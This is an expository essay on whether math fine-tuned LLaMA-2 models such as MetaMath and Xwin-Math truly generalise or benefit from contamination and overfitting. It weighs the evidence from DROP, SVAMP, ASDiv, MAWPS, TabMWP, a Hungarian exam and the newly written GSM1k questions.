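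| Source | Set-up | Base LLaMA-2-7B on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3-shot, F1 | 37.9 |
| Bekbayev and colleagues | InstructEval, probably 3-shot | 31.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3-shot, F1 | 7.7 |
| *LoRA Land* | ROUGE | 1.0 |

For the 70B model, Zheng and colleagues report 12.1, while Meta reports 70.2. The 58-point gap can't reflect a difference in ability, because both scores are for the same model, with the same number of examples and nominally the same measure. Zheng and colleagues' low scores resemble those on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where the scorer marked models down for text they wrote after the answer, but may have another cause. Zheng and colleagues warn against comparing scores from papers with different prompts and answer parsing.

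MetaMath would appear to have gained 29 points on DROP against the baseline of 7.7, or to have lost a little against the baseline of 37.9, but neither comparison is sound. Measuring the change would require running LLaMA-2 through Yu and colleagues' own set-up, with some help for the base model on the answer format.

### Other reasons for MetaMath's lead

If we compare MetaMath only with the rival models, and not with the base model, its lead could still come from something other than better ability with numbers.

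Answer extraction could explain the difference in DROP scores. Yu and colleagues describe their prompt and extraction rule for GSM8K and MATH, but not for DROP. If they used the same rule, a model would score zero on any question where it didn't write "The answer is:". This is less worrying because the sample SFT, RFT and WizardMath answers to math problems in their appendix all end with that phrase. But DROP questions come with a long passage and look very different from math problems, so these models may have omitted the phrase more often there.

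*Loop Dropout* (2026), which reuses MetaMath's evaluation scripts to test a different training method, also measures the gain on only the problems where both models gave an extractable answer. The same check would be easy to run on MetaMath's DROP results. If MetaMath still led on those problems, answer extraction could not fully explain its lead.

The teacher model's style is a more serious rival explanation. LLaMA-2 learnt from 395,000 examples in the style of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is orderly and spells out each step. It may have picked up general habits, such as restating the relevant facts before calculating, that would also help it answer questions about a football report.

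An experiment in the MetaMath paper shows how much the teacher model's writing matters. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 7,473 GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions with wrong final answers, matching the number of training questions in GSM8K. The model scored 43.6% on GSM8K, about the same as the 41.6% it scored after training on GSM8K's original, correct solutions. Training on correct GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions gave 52.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions were still useful because many of their steps were right.

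The DROP scores fit this explanation. SFT and RFT had no stronger model to learn from, and they are nearly level on DROP despite RFT's clear lead on GSM8K. WizardMath and MetaMath learnt from OpenAI models, and both score higher. Four models are too few to prove anything, especially as they had different amounts of training data. If the teacher is the explanation, MetaMath's improvement is still real and not benchmark hacking, but the DROP result would be little evidence of whether training on two dozen versions of each question is a good idea.

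The 70B model has a further complication, its lighter tuning. LoRA, the method behind QLoRA, freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains only a correction, so that the new matrix is

$$W + \gamma AB$$

where *A* has just *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *γ* is a scaling factor. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how much the model can change. QLoRA does the same with a compressed copy of *W*. Yu and colleagues used a rank of 96, while WizardMath-70B probably had full fine-tuning. A model that changes less may forget less of what it could do before, including reading long passages.

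Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on MetaMathQA, MetaMath's training data, and tested it on three benchmarks outside math: HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). After four passes over the data, the average score was 61.6% with LoRA at rank 16, 60.8% at rank 64, 59.9% at rank 256, and 59.0% with full fine-tuning.

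By interpolation, a rank of 96 would save between one and two points, much less than MetaMath-70B's 9.2-point lead on DROP. However, a 70B model may behave differently, and the ability to read a DROP passage may be easier to damage than the skills in these three tests. The lighter tuning may well explain part of the 70B result, but it can't explain the 7B and 13B results because those MetaMath models were fully fine-tuned.

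A training method can also both improve the GSM8K score and reduce forgetting. In *Least but not Last*, LLaMA-2-7B scored 64.6% on GSM8K after tuning with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, and 61.2% with OLoRA, another variant. The PiSSA model also forgot less by the paper's measure (3.26 against 4.31, where lower is better). Had Yu and colleagues compared these two models on DROP, the PiSSA model might well have scored higher even if tuning had improved neither model's DROP score.

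### Would a hacked model have failed?

To see what MetaMath's result can rule out, let *H* be the hypothesis that a model is guilty of some kind of benchmark hacking, and say that it passes the test if it beats its rivals on DROP. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

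Passing the DROP test is evidence against benchmark hacking only if a model whose gains come from hacking is less likely to pass than one whose gains are real. If both are equally likely to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is not evidence either way, however high the score. Whether hacking makes a pass less likely depends on which of the four kinds of hacking is involved.

**Contamination.** Suppose a model can really solve 54.9% of GSM8K-style problems, as WizardMath-7B does, but has also memorised a quarter of the test questions. If *a* is its true accuracy and *m* the share it has memorised, and if it always answers memorised questions correctly, its score is

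$$m + (1-m)a = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.549 \approx 0.66$$

This is almost exactly MetaMath-7B's score. The assumption about memorised questions is realistic, since in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) LLaMA-2-7B answered 96% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly after training on them. The example shows only that about 330 memorised questions are enough to produce an 11-point lead on GSM8K, not that MetaMath's lead came from memorisation. Adding 330 questions to a training set of 395,000 would not noticeably change the model's DROP score.

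MetaMath's lead over WizardMath on DROP is some evidence against the idea that memorised questions fully explain its lead on GSM8K, since memorising those questions would give it no particular reason to lead on DROP as well. But the result is compatible with a mixture of memorisation and real ability. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on GSM8K that has memorised 16% of the test would also score about 66%, and its real advantage over WizardMath could still put it ahead on DROP.

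Other evidence against contamination is more direct. Yu and colleagues built MetaMathQA from the training questions and released it, so anyone can search it for test questions. Biderman and colleagues trained on the released data and reached 64.2% on GSM8K, so the high score doesn't depend on secret data. They attributed the difference from the original result to small differences in settings. LLaMA-2 may have seen some test questions in pretraining, but its base score of 14.6% suggests it had not memorised many, and the rivals started from the same model.

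The later version of the WizardMath paper went further. For each test question, it retrieved the five most similar training examples, used GPT-4 to judge the similarity and removed the closest matches, about 30,000 of 448,000 examples in all. A search like this is a much better defence against a charge of contamination than a DROP score.

The DROP test is most useful for checking whether training on near-copies of GSM8K questions only narrows a model's skill. A model that had learnt only the habits of GSM8K's writers would gain nothing from them on a football report, and would probably lose some of its reading ability. MetaMath trained on about 26 examples for each original question, and SFT on one. If the extra variants had only narrowed the model's skill, MetaMath should have scored lower than SFT on DROP, but it scored 11.3 points higher.

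The DROP result is reasonable evidence that MetaMath's gain on GSM8K doesn't come entirely from training on near-copies of GSM8K questions, but it can't show how much of the gain is general. MetaMath-7B leads SFT by 24.9 points on GSM8K. Even if only ten of those points came from a better grasp of word problems and the rest from familiarity with GSM8K's style, MetaMath-7B could still score higher on DROP. The teacher model may also account for some or all of the difference between the two models.

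A model whose GSM8K gains came from test-task training might be more likely to pass the DROP test, because practising GSM8K's task also prepares it for DROP questions with numerical answers. Yu and colleagues left out the questions with text answers, which made DROP more like the task their model had practised. A high score is therefore compatible with any amount of test-task training.

The DROP test would not reveal test-set selection. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good models and reports the one with the best GSM8K score. The standard error on 1,319 questions is about 1.3 points, and the best of ten independent draws is on average 1.5 standard errors above the mean, so selection adds about two points through luck. The chosen model's DROP score would still be about average for the ten, so it would pass or fail according to its real ability. Two points is far too little to explain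 most of MetaMath's 11.6-point GSM8K lead over WizardMath at 7B, but selection could account for the entire 0.7-point lead at 70B.

The DROP result makes it unlikely that MetaMath's training taught it only GSM8K's style. The result is weak evidence against contamination and practically no evidence against test-task training or selection. Yu and colleagues' claim, which covers benchmark hacking in general, goes well beyond what the result supports.

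### How an honest model can fail

The test can also err in the other direction. Imagine a model that has done nothing wrong and has become better at calculating, but whose reading has suffered. Treat a correct DROP answer as the result of two steps, finding the right facts (probability *f*) and then calculating correctly with them (probability *c*), so that the score is *f* × *c*. With made-up figures:

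| | Finds the facts | Calculates correctly | DROP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| After fine-tuning | 48% | 75% | 36% |

The model's calculation has improved by 15 points, but forgetting has offset the gain and its score has not changed. With slightly more forgetting, the score would fall, and a tester might mistake the real improvement in calculation for benchmark hacking. The same offset could explain why MetaMath and the base model have nearly identical scores, if those scores were comparable.

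Forgetting of this kind does happen with MetaMathQA. Biderman and colleagues trained separate models for different lengths of time, and with full fine-tuning they found:

| Passes over MetaMathQA | GSM8K | Average on three tests outside math |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| 16 | 59.9 | 55.9 |

Most of the gain on GSM8K comes in the first pass, and training beyond four passes makes the model worse at everything measured. MetaMath was trained for three passes, so it probably avoided the worst of this decline. None of the three tests requires reading a long passage, though, so they may miss damage that matters for DROP. Researchers use such tests partly because developers rarely release a model's pretraining data. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses the same three as a stand-in for that data.

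DROP scores can fall after fine-tuning that has nothing to do with math benchmarks. Bekbayev and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conversations from a chat app and a public set of dialogues. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 45.9 to 49.3, but its DROP score fell from 31.6 to 28.1. When they did not filter out conversations in which an assistant declined to answer, the DROP score fell to 22.6. By the logic of the MetaMath test, this nine-point fall would suggest benchmark hacking, even though the models were not tuned for a math benchmark.

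Length could also lower the DROP score of a model whose math gains reflect real generalisation. Yu and colleagues split GSM8K's test questions into three equal groups by length and found that MetaMath and the models they compared it with all did worse on the longer questions. DROP passages are several times longer than a typical GSM8K problem. Answer format could lower the score too, because a math-tuned model that had learnt to include units in its answers could calculate correctly and still get zero on exact match.

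### A test that could support the claim

A better experiment would include the base model and test it with the same prompts, stopping rule and scorer as the fine-tuned models. Zero-shot prompts alone could understate the base model's ability, because it might continue the passage instead of answering the question. Testers could give every model the same three solved examples, with written steps, and report zero-shot scores separately. They should also report how often the scorer failed to extract an answer from each model's output, and read a sample of those outputs.

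A second control would fine-tune LLaMA-2 on the same number of GPT-3.5-Turbo answers, each ending in "The answer is:", but to questions that involve no math. This model would learn GPT-3.5-Turbo's style and the answer format without practice with numbers. If it matched MetaMath on DROP, math training could not be the reason for MetaMath's score.

Testing at several stages of training, as Biderman and colleagues did with their models, would also help, because a single test at the end can't separate early gains from later ones. If DROP scores rose along with GSM8K scores during the first pass through the data, then stopped while GSM8K scores kept climbing, the later gains would be suspect.

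Finally, the testers should sort the DROP questions by operation. Yu and colleagues' decision to drop the text answers was understandable, but it threw away a natural comparison group. Selection questions require reading and no arithmetic, so forgetting should hurt them about as much as it hurts the others, while better arithmetic should not help. Write *A* for accuracy on questions that need a calculation and *S* for accuracy on selection questions. The quantity of interest is then

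$$(A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{base}}) - (S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{base}})$$

This difference would be clearly positive if the model became better with numbers and worse at reading, even if its overall DROP score fell. It would be close to zero if the model had only learnt to give tidier answers, provided the tidiness helped both groups of questions equally. That assumption is weak, because a math model has practised giving numbers and not names. Testers could therefore also take the questions with numerical answers and compare those whose answer is printed in the passage with those whose answer the model has to work out.

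With 1,000 questions in each group, the standard error of this difference would be at most about 3 points, and smaller in practice because the models answer the same questions. DROP has enough questions for this, but Dua and colleagues labelled only 350 by operation, so someone would have to label the rest.

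## Transfer to other math datasets

DROP was an unusual choice, because most researchers test whether a math model's gains carry over by trying it on another set of math problems. They fine-tune on questions derived from GSM8K or MATH, then test on a dataset not used in training. This is convenient because nearly all the answers are numbers and the model can write its solutions in the form it has learnt. A good result is stronger evidence of generalisation when the second dataset differs more from the training data.

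### From GSM8K to MATH and back

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early version of this check in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K alone and tested it zero-shot on the prealgebra questions in MATH that had no diagrams. With a majority vote over 96 attempts per question, one of their best models scored 82.2% on GSM8K and 35.4% on prealgebra. They called this noticeable generalisation because GPT-3 had scored only 7.7%, but that comparison mixes the effect of training on GSM8K with the difference between the two base models. A larger model trained on much more mathematical text had already reached 71% on prealgebra.

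In a cleaner experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on only the GSM8K part or only the MATH part of MetaMath's training data, then tested each model on both benchmarks.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K, original solutions (plain SFT) | 41.6 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K, new solutions by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.6 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K, all variants | 64.4 | 5.7 |
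| MATH, original solutions (plain SFT) | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| MATH, new solutions by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.4 | 12.9 |
| MATH, all variants | 34.6 | 17.7 |

The GSM8K variants added 22.8 points over plain SFT on GSM8K but only 2.7 on MATH, or about 135 more correct answers out of 5,000. The gain on MATH is small, though too large to be sampling error. The MATH variants added 13.0 points on MATH and 20.8 on GSM8K, so their gain was larger on the benchmark the model had not trained on.

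This asymmetry is not very surprising, because competition problems use school arithmetic along with much else. Practice on MATH therefore covers a good part of what GSM8K requires, but GSM8K offers no practice in precalculus. GSM8K is also easier, so a small improvement in the model can correct many more answers there than on MATH.

It is less clear what the model learnt from the MATH variants. Plain SFT on MATH did not improve accuracy on GSM8K (13.8% against 14.6% for the base model). Training on new solutions to the same MATH questions doubled the score to 28.4%, and this increase is about 70% of the whole gain. The tenfold increase in training examples or the orderly style of GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions could explain it, and neither has much to do with rewording or reversing questions.

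A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *MuggleMath*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI models to rewrite each training question in five ways, such as changing the numbers, introducing percentages or adding a condition. They trained LLaMA models on the rewritten questions, then fine-tuned them again on the other benchmark's original training questions before testing. This is therefore not strictly a zero-shot test.

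Training LLaMA-2-7B on about 300,000 MATH examples before training it on GSM8K raised its GSM8K score only from 40.3% to 45.4%, while adding 30,000 GSM8K variants raised it to 58%. Training on GSM8K showed little sign of improving performance on MATH. LLaMA-2-7B scored 5.8% on a sample of 500 MATH questions with no GSM8K training and between 5.6% and 8.4% with various amounts of it, with a standard error of about one point on each score. The title of an earlier version of the paper stated that such augmentation "cannot help" out-of-domain math reasoning.

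Training on variants of MATH questions raised GSM8K scores by 21 points in one experiment and 5 in the other. The most likely reason for the difference is that the second experiment added a round of fine-tuning on 7,473 real GSM8K questions, which would teach the model what those questions look like and how to set out an answer even without the variants. If most of the 21-point gain came from that kind of knowledge, most of it should disappear in the second experiment, and it does. However, the two papers used different variants and teacher models, and the second round of training may also have overwritten some of what the model learnt in the first.

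Li, Yuan and colleagues also examined LLaMA-2-7B's internal representations of the questions. The GSM8K variants were in the same region as the original GSM8K questions, while most MATH questions were elsewhere. Some MATH questions fell among the GSM8K ones, but even in overlapping subjects such as prealgebra, the variants brought little improvement.

### SVAMP, ASDiv, MAWPS and TabMWP

MATH may be too hard a test for a model trained only on school arithmetic. Four easier datasets have become the usual alternatives. SVAMP has 1,000 elementary problems, and ASDiv has a test set of 2,305 problems with deliberately varied wording and types. MAWPS is a 2016 collection of word problems, and TabMWP pairs each problem with a table of data.

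Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Key-Point-Driven Data Synthesis with its Enhancement on Mathematical Reasoning*, give scores for many models on all four, and Li, Yuan and colleagues add their own. For models built on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (with solved examples) | 13.3 | 38.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 31.1 |
| Plain SFT on GSM8K and MATH | 41.3 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 27.8 |
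| WizardMath | 54.9 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 | 38.1 |
| MetaMath | 66.6 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| MuggleMath, GSM8K variants | 68.4 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 89.8 | 35.6 |
| MuggleMath, MATH variants | – | 53.0 | 59.7 | 68.5 | 41.9 |

Both papers report the same figures on the four datasets for the base model, plain SFT and WizardMath, so these rows probably come from a single set of measurements.

After plain SFT, the GSM8K score triples while the scores on all four other datasets slip, which is the pattern people fear. The 70B model shows the same pattern, with GSM8K rising by 11.5 points and the others falling by between 4.5 and 9.6. At 13B, however, scores on three of the four other datasets rise.

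The comparison isn't fair to SFT, because the base models had solved examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned ones did not. Solved examples can make a large difference to a base model. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports a GSM8K score of 2.5% for base LLaMA-2-7B, while other papers report 13% to 15%. If removing the examples lowered its SVAMP score similarly, the base model might well have scored below SFT.

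Comparing MetaMath with plain SFT avoids this problem, since neither model was given solved examples in its prompt. MetaMath leads by 25 points on GSM8K, 37 on SVAMP, 25 on ASDiv, 27 on MAWPS and 16 on TabMWP. Its full GSM8K lead therefore carries over to three of the other four datasets.

Li, Yuan and colleagues suspect that their model did well on these supposedly out-of-distribution datasets because the datasets resemble GSM8K, which would make the result less impressive. Their results support this. Training on GSM8K variants gave higher scores than training on MATH variants on SVAMP (by 18 points), ASDiv (10) and MAWPS (21), but a lower score on TabMWP. The GSM8K variants raised the base model's score by 33 points on SVAMP, but by less than 5 on TabMWP.

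Huang and colleagues found the same split. When they added 613,000 synthetic examples based on GSM8K to a large training mixture for Mistral-7B, the model's scores rose by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 4.8 on MAWPS, 3.1 on SVAMP and 2.2 on ASDiv, but fell by 0.3 on MATH and 3.1 on TabMWP. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS behave like extra GSM8K tests written by other people. TabMWP is more independent of GSM8K, so gains on it deserve more weight.

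At 70B, the four datasets also help explain the DROP result. MetaMath and WizardMath score the same on GSM8K, but MetaMath leads by 5.8 points on SVAMP, 7.8 on ASDiv, 9.2 on MAWPS and 13.6 on TabMWP. WizardMath scores below the base model on MAWPS and TabMWP. MetaMath's 9-point lead on DROP therefore can't be due only to better reading of long passages. WizardMath's training may have been narrower, or MetaMath's lighter tuning at this size may have helped here too. Either way, two models with the same GSM8K score can differ considerably on problems that look similar.

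### A Hungarian school exam

Another option is an exam written without language models in mind. When xAI released Grok-1 in 2023, it reported a score on the Hungarian national high school finals in mathematics, and other developers adopted the test. The test has 33 problems, and people mark the answers by hand.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, used it to check their Xwin-Math models. To make training data, they showed GPT-4 Turbo a question from GSM8K or MATH and asked for a new one, which GPT-4 Turbo then checked and solved. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-70B on different mixtures:

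| Model | Exam score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 |
| Xwin-Math-70B, 240,000 GSM8K-style and 240,000 MATH-style examples | 65 |
| Xwin-Math-70B, 480,000 MATH-style examples | 59 |
| Grok-1 | 59 |
| Xwin-Math-70B, 120,000 MATH-style examples | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 |
| Xwin-Math-70B, 480,000 GSM8K-style examples | 22 |

The versions trained on 480,000 examples are a good comparison because they differ only in the kind of question. The model trained on GSM8K-style questions alone scored about half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the exam. The same recipe, with 960,000 GSM8K-style examples, produced a 70B model that scored 90.6% on GSM8K, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 80.8%. A ranking based on GSM8K would therefore have put these models in the opposite order.

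Li, Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is "no significant benchmark overfitting" in their model, citing the mixed-data model's second place and a plot of exam scores against GSM8K scores. Huang and colleagues reason similarly about their own model, which was also trained on both kinds of question. The conclusion is reasonable for the mixed-data model, since a model that had only picked up the quirks of two benchmarks shouldn't come close to GPT-4 on an unrelated exam. It doesn't extend to the GSM8K-only model, whose GSM8K score was a very poor guide to its general mathematical ability. That model may not have overfitted either, since a high school exam covers topics that GSM8K doesn't. An exam score for the base model would show whether the GSM8K-style training had helped a little, made no difference or caused harm.

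A single exam of this size can settle only large differences. If each problem is simply right or wrong, the standard error on a score of 65% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{33}} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8 points, which gives a 95% range from roughly 49% to 81%. The 6 points between mixed and MATH-style data amount to two problems and could easily be chance. The mixed-data model's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is about two standard errors, which is suggestive. Only the 43-point gap to the GSM8K-only model, nearly four standard errors, is beyond reasonable doubt. Hand marking adds some error too, especially if the markers give part credit or know which model they are marking.

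Li, Wang and colleagues also infer that LLaMA-2-7B could already do the math and that fine-tuning made it more reliable, which fits both the good transfer to SVAMP and the bad exam result. After training on just 7,500 examples, the model got 49.5% of GSM8K questions right at the first attempt, but it produced at least one correct answer in 256 attempts for 97.7% of them. More training data raised first-attempt accuracy a lot but barely changed the 256-attempt figure. The 97.7% overstates what the model could do, because GSM8K's answers are often small whole numbers and some of the correct ones must have been lucky guesses.

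They then modelled the chance of solving a problem with *s* steps as *pˢ*, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right. Their estimate of *p* on GSM8K rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. For a four-step problem, this raises the chance of success from 0.789⁴ ≈ 39% to 0.942⁴ ≈ 79%. Fewer errors per step should help with almost any arithmetic word problem, whichever dataset it comes from, but not with a geometry question if the model doesn't know which steps to take.

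### How papers run the check in 2026

Liang and colleagues tried to control the distance between training and test data instead of borrowing whatever dataset was available. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, a newer and stronger base model, on 30,000 examples from MetaMath's training set and tested on GSM8K. In one run they picked the examples at random. In others they chose examples that differed from GSM8K in topic, in the size of the answer or in complexity, which they measured as

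$$\frac{|\text{steps in the example} - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps in GSM8K.

| Training examples | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 64.4 |
| Random | 39.1 | 79.2 |
| Different topics | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Different number of steps | 36.6 | 79.5 |
| Different size of answer | 38.7 | 79.1 |
| Random, with the written steps removed | 8.2 | 19.4 |

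The choice of examples hardly mattered; the largest fall was 2.6 points. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a model doesn't need training questions that closely match GSM8K's in length or subject. But the shifts are small. Liang and colleagues describe them as "within-family", and about three-fifths of MetaMath's training set is rewritten GSM8K questions. Their measure of topic compares each example with only the top 20 GSM8K keywords, so an ordinary word problem about an unusual object can count as different.

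In the last row, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45 points lower after learning to give answers without steps than it did with no fine-tuning. It presumably could still do the arithmetic. If changing the form of the answers can cause such a drop, a transfer test between two models that write answers differently may be a poor measure of their math ability.

The older word problems are now largely too easy for newer models, so researchers have moved to harder datasets. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from MATH questions and used one model to write harder problems and a verifier to remove the invalid ones. They then trained another model to solve the rest by reinforcement learning. They tested this solver on MATH, GSM8K and several sets of competition and university-level problems, including the AIME papers from 2024 to 2026.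 Its average score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%. It beat a rival method, R-Zero, on every benchmark except GSM8K, an exception they attribute to the difference between their hard problems and primary-school arithmetic. GSM8K has thus become an out-of-distribution test for models trained on harder problems.

The meaning of "out-of-domain" has also shifted. In 2023, the MuggleMath paper used the term for transfer from MATH to GSM8K. *MetaOPD* (2026), which presents a way for a small model to learn from a larger one, trains on MATH and reports results on six math benchmarks. It treats all six as main results and uses "out-of-domain" only for science questions, general knowledge and instruction following.

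### What such tests expose and what they miss

Memorisation of test questions is the easiest problem to detect. The imaginary model in the discussion of DROP had only WizardMath-7B's real ability but matched MetaMath-7B on GSM8K by memorisation. The memorised questions wouldn't help it on SVAMP, so it should score about the same as WizardMath-7B, 57.3%. MetaMath-7B scored 68.8%. With 1,000 questions, the gap is about five standard errors, so memorisation alone can't explain MetaMath-7B's lead. This is better evidence than the DROP result because SVAMP doesn't require new reading skills, so a model with real gains is less likely to fail.

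A model that has learnt only a single question template should also fail. For example, if it has learnt that GSM8K problems tend to mention every quantity once and in order, it will do worse on a dataset whose problems are written differently. ASDiv is a sensible choice for this test because its wording is varied.

A model whose skill is confined to arithmetic word problems will easily pass a transfer test on similar datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues' GSM8K-style training kept improving scores on SVAMP and ASDiv as they added data, so by the usual check it generalised well. But the same kind of training produced the model that scored 22 on the Hungarian exam. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are also no better than DROP at revealing training on the test task, and they are so alike that agreement between them adds little evidence.

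The second dataset may also be contaminated. MAWPS dates from 2016, ASDiv from 2020 and SVAMP from 2021, so recent base models may have seen all three in pretraining. Fine-tuning data can also contain test questions. Huang and colleagues combined several public collections of math problems and removed duplicates among them, but this would not remove questions that also appear in the transfer tests. A model that has seen both benchmarks will do well on both, and the transfer test will seem to confirm the original score.

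High baseline scores make transfer hard to judge even without contamination. The base model Qwen1.5-72B scored 95.9% on MAWPS and 82.5% on SVAMP. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning raised its GSM8K score by 9.4 points and its MATH score by 20.1, but lowered its MAWPS and SVAMP scores by 0.4 points each. MAWPS left almost no room for improvement, so that result can't show whether the gains were general. SVAMP left more room, but its score still fell, while ASDiv rose by 4.1 points and TabMWP by 24.7. A researcher who reported only one of these four datasets could have found anything from a slight loss to a large gain.

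## Newly written questions that match the old benchmark

A low score on another math dataset can mean that the model had memorised part of GSM8K, or that the other dataset is harder or covers different topics. To separate these explanations, researchers write new questions that resemble the old ones as closely as possible. If both sets are equally hard and only the old one could have been in the training data, a model that does much worse on the new set has probably benefited from exposure to the old one.

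The expected gap is easy to work out. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the old test and can solve a share *a* of such questions unaided, the gap is

$$\big(m + (1-m)a\big) - a = m(1-a)$$

The imaginary model from the discussion of DROP, which had memorised a quarter of GSM8K's test questions, would score about 66% on the old test and 55% on the new one. With around 1,200 questions in each set, that gap is more than five standard errors, so comparing the two scores would reveal the memorisation, which a DROP score would not have done.

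### How people wrote GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of this kind for GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The published version of the paper uses 1,205 questions and reports drops in accuracy of up to 8 points. An early version, with a slightly different number of questions, reported drops of up to 13%. The figures below are from the published version.

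Paid annotators in the United States wrote the questions without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K questions that took about the same number of steps, and had to write an original problem with that many steps. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24. Each share has to rise by 24 / 6 = $4, so Lee should sell at $44.

The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. A second group solved them without seeing the intended answers, and only the 1,419 problems on which the two answers agreed were kept. An audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and large numbers are harder for models, so Zhang and colleagues discarded another 170 to make the two sets' answers more similar in size. The project cost about $180,000.

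They then checked the match in three ways:

- Annotators saw four GSM8K questions and one new one, and earned a reward for finding the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen annotators solved as many questions as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

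The first check is good evidence that the style matches, but the other two are weaker. With so few solvers, the standard error on the difference is about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could be slightly easier or slightly harder. GPT-2, one of the old models, solved fewer than 1% of the questions in either set. The main results are better evidence about difficulty, because many models scored the same on both sets, which would be unlikely if the new questions were much harder.

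### Which models lost points

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, each with five solved examples from GSM8K's training set in the prompt. Fifty-two of the models scored lower on the new questions, but more than half of the 63 either gained or lost less than two points. For most models, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is between one and two points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
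|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Xwin-Math-7B (version 1.0) | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 |

A single three-point drop means little, so Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns within model families. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral did worse on the new questions. The drop was less consistent across Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama, and the leading models of the time hardly showed it.

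The prompt affects some of these results. With the standard prompt, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 3 points higher on GSM1k. With a prompt that used other examples and a different answer format, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on GSM1k, one of the largest drops in the study. The scoring program had presumably failed to extract most of the model's answers under the standard prompt. The other prompt also widened the gap for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so "no sign of overfitting" is a little too strong even for the best models.

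### Skill and memory in the same model

Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new questions but still solved half of them. That is almost as many as LLaMA-2-70B solved with more than 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an overfitted model can still reason, just not as well as its benchmark score suggests. If memorised questions explain Phi-2's whole gap, then by the formula above it had memorised about an eighth of the test.

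Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the strongest models showed no drop. Their developers may have kept the test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve new questions whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model.

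The formula supports them, but it also shows that the test becomes less sensitive as the model's real ability grows, because the gap *m*(1 − *a*) shrinks. If GPT-4o had memorised a quarter of GSM8K, that would add only 0.25 × 7.1 ≈ 1.8 points to its score, which is less than two standard errors. GSM1k therefore can't show whether GPT-4o had seen GSM8K, though it does show that GPT-4o could score well without having seen the questions.

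Zhang and colleagues did not test MetaMath, but they did test several math models along with the base models underneath them, all with the same prompt. This allows the comparison that was missing from the DROP experiment:

| Base model and math model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B → Xwin-Math-7B | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B → Xwin-Math-13B | 42.4 | 35.0 |
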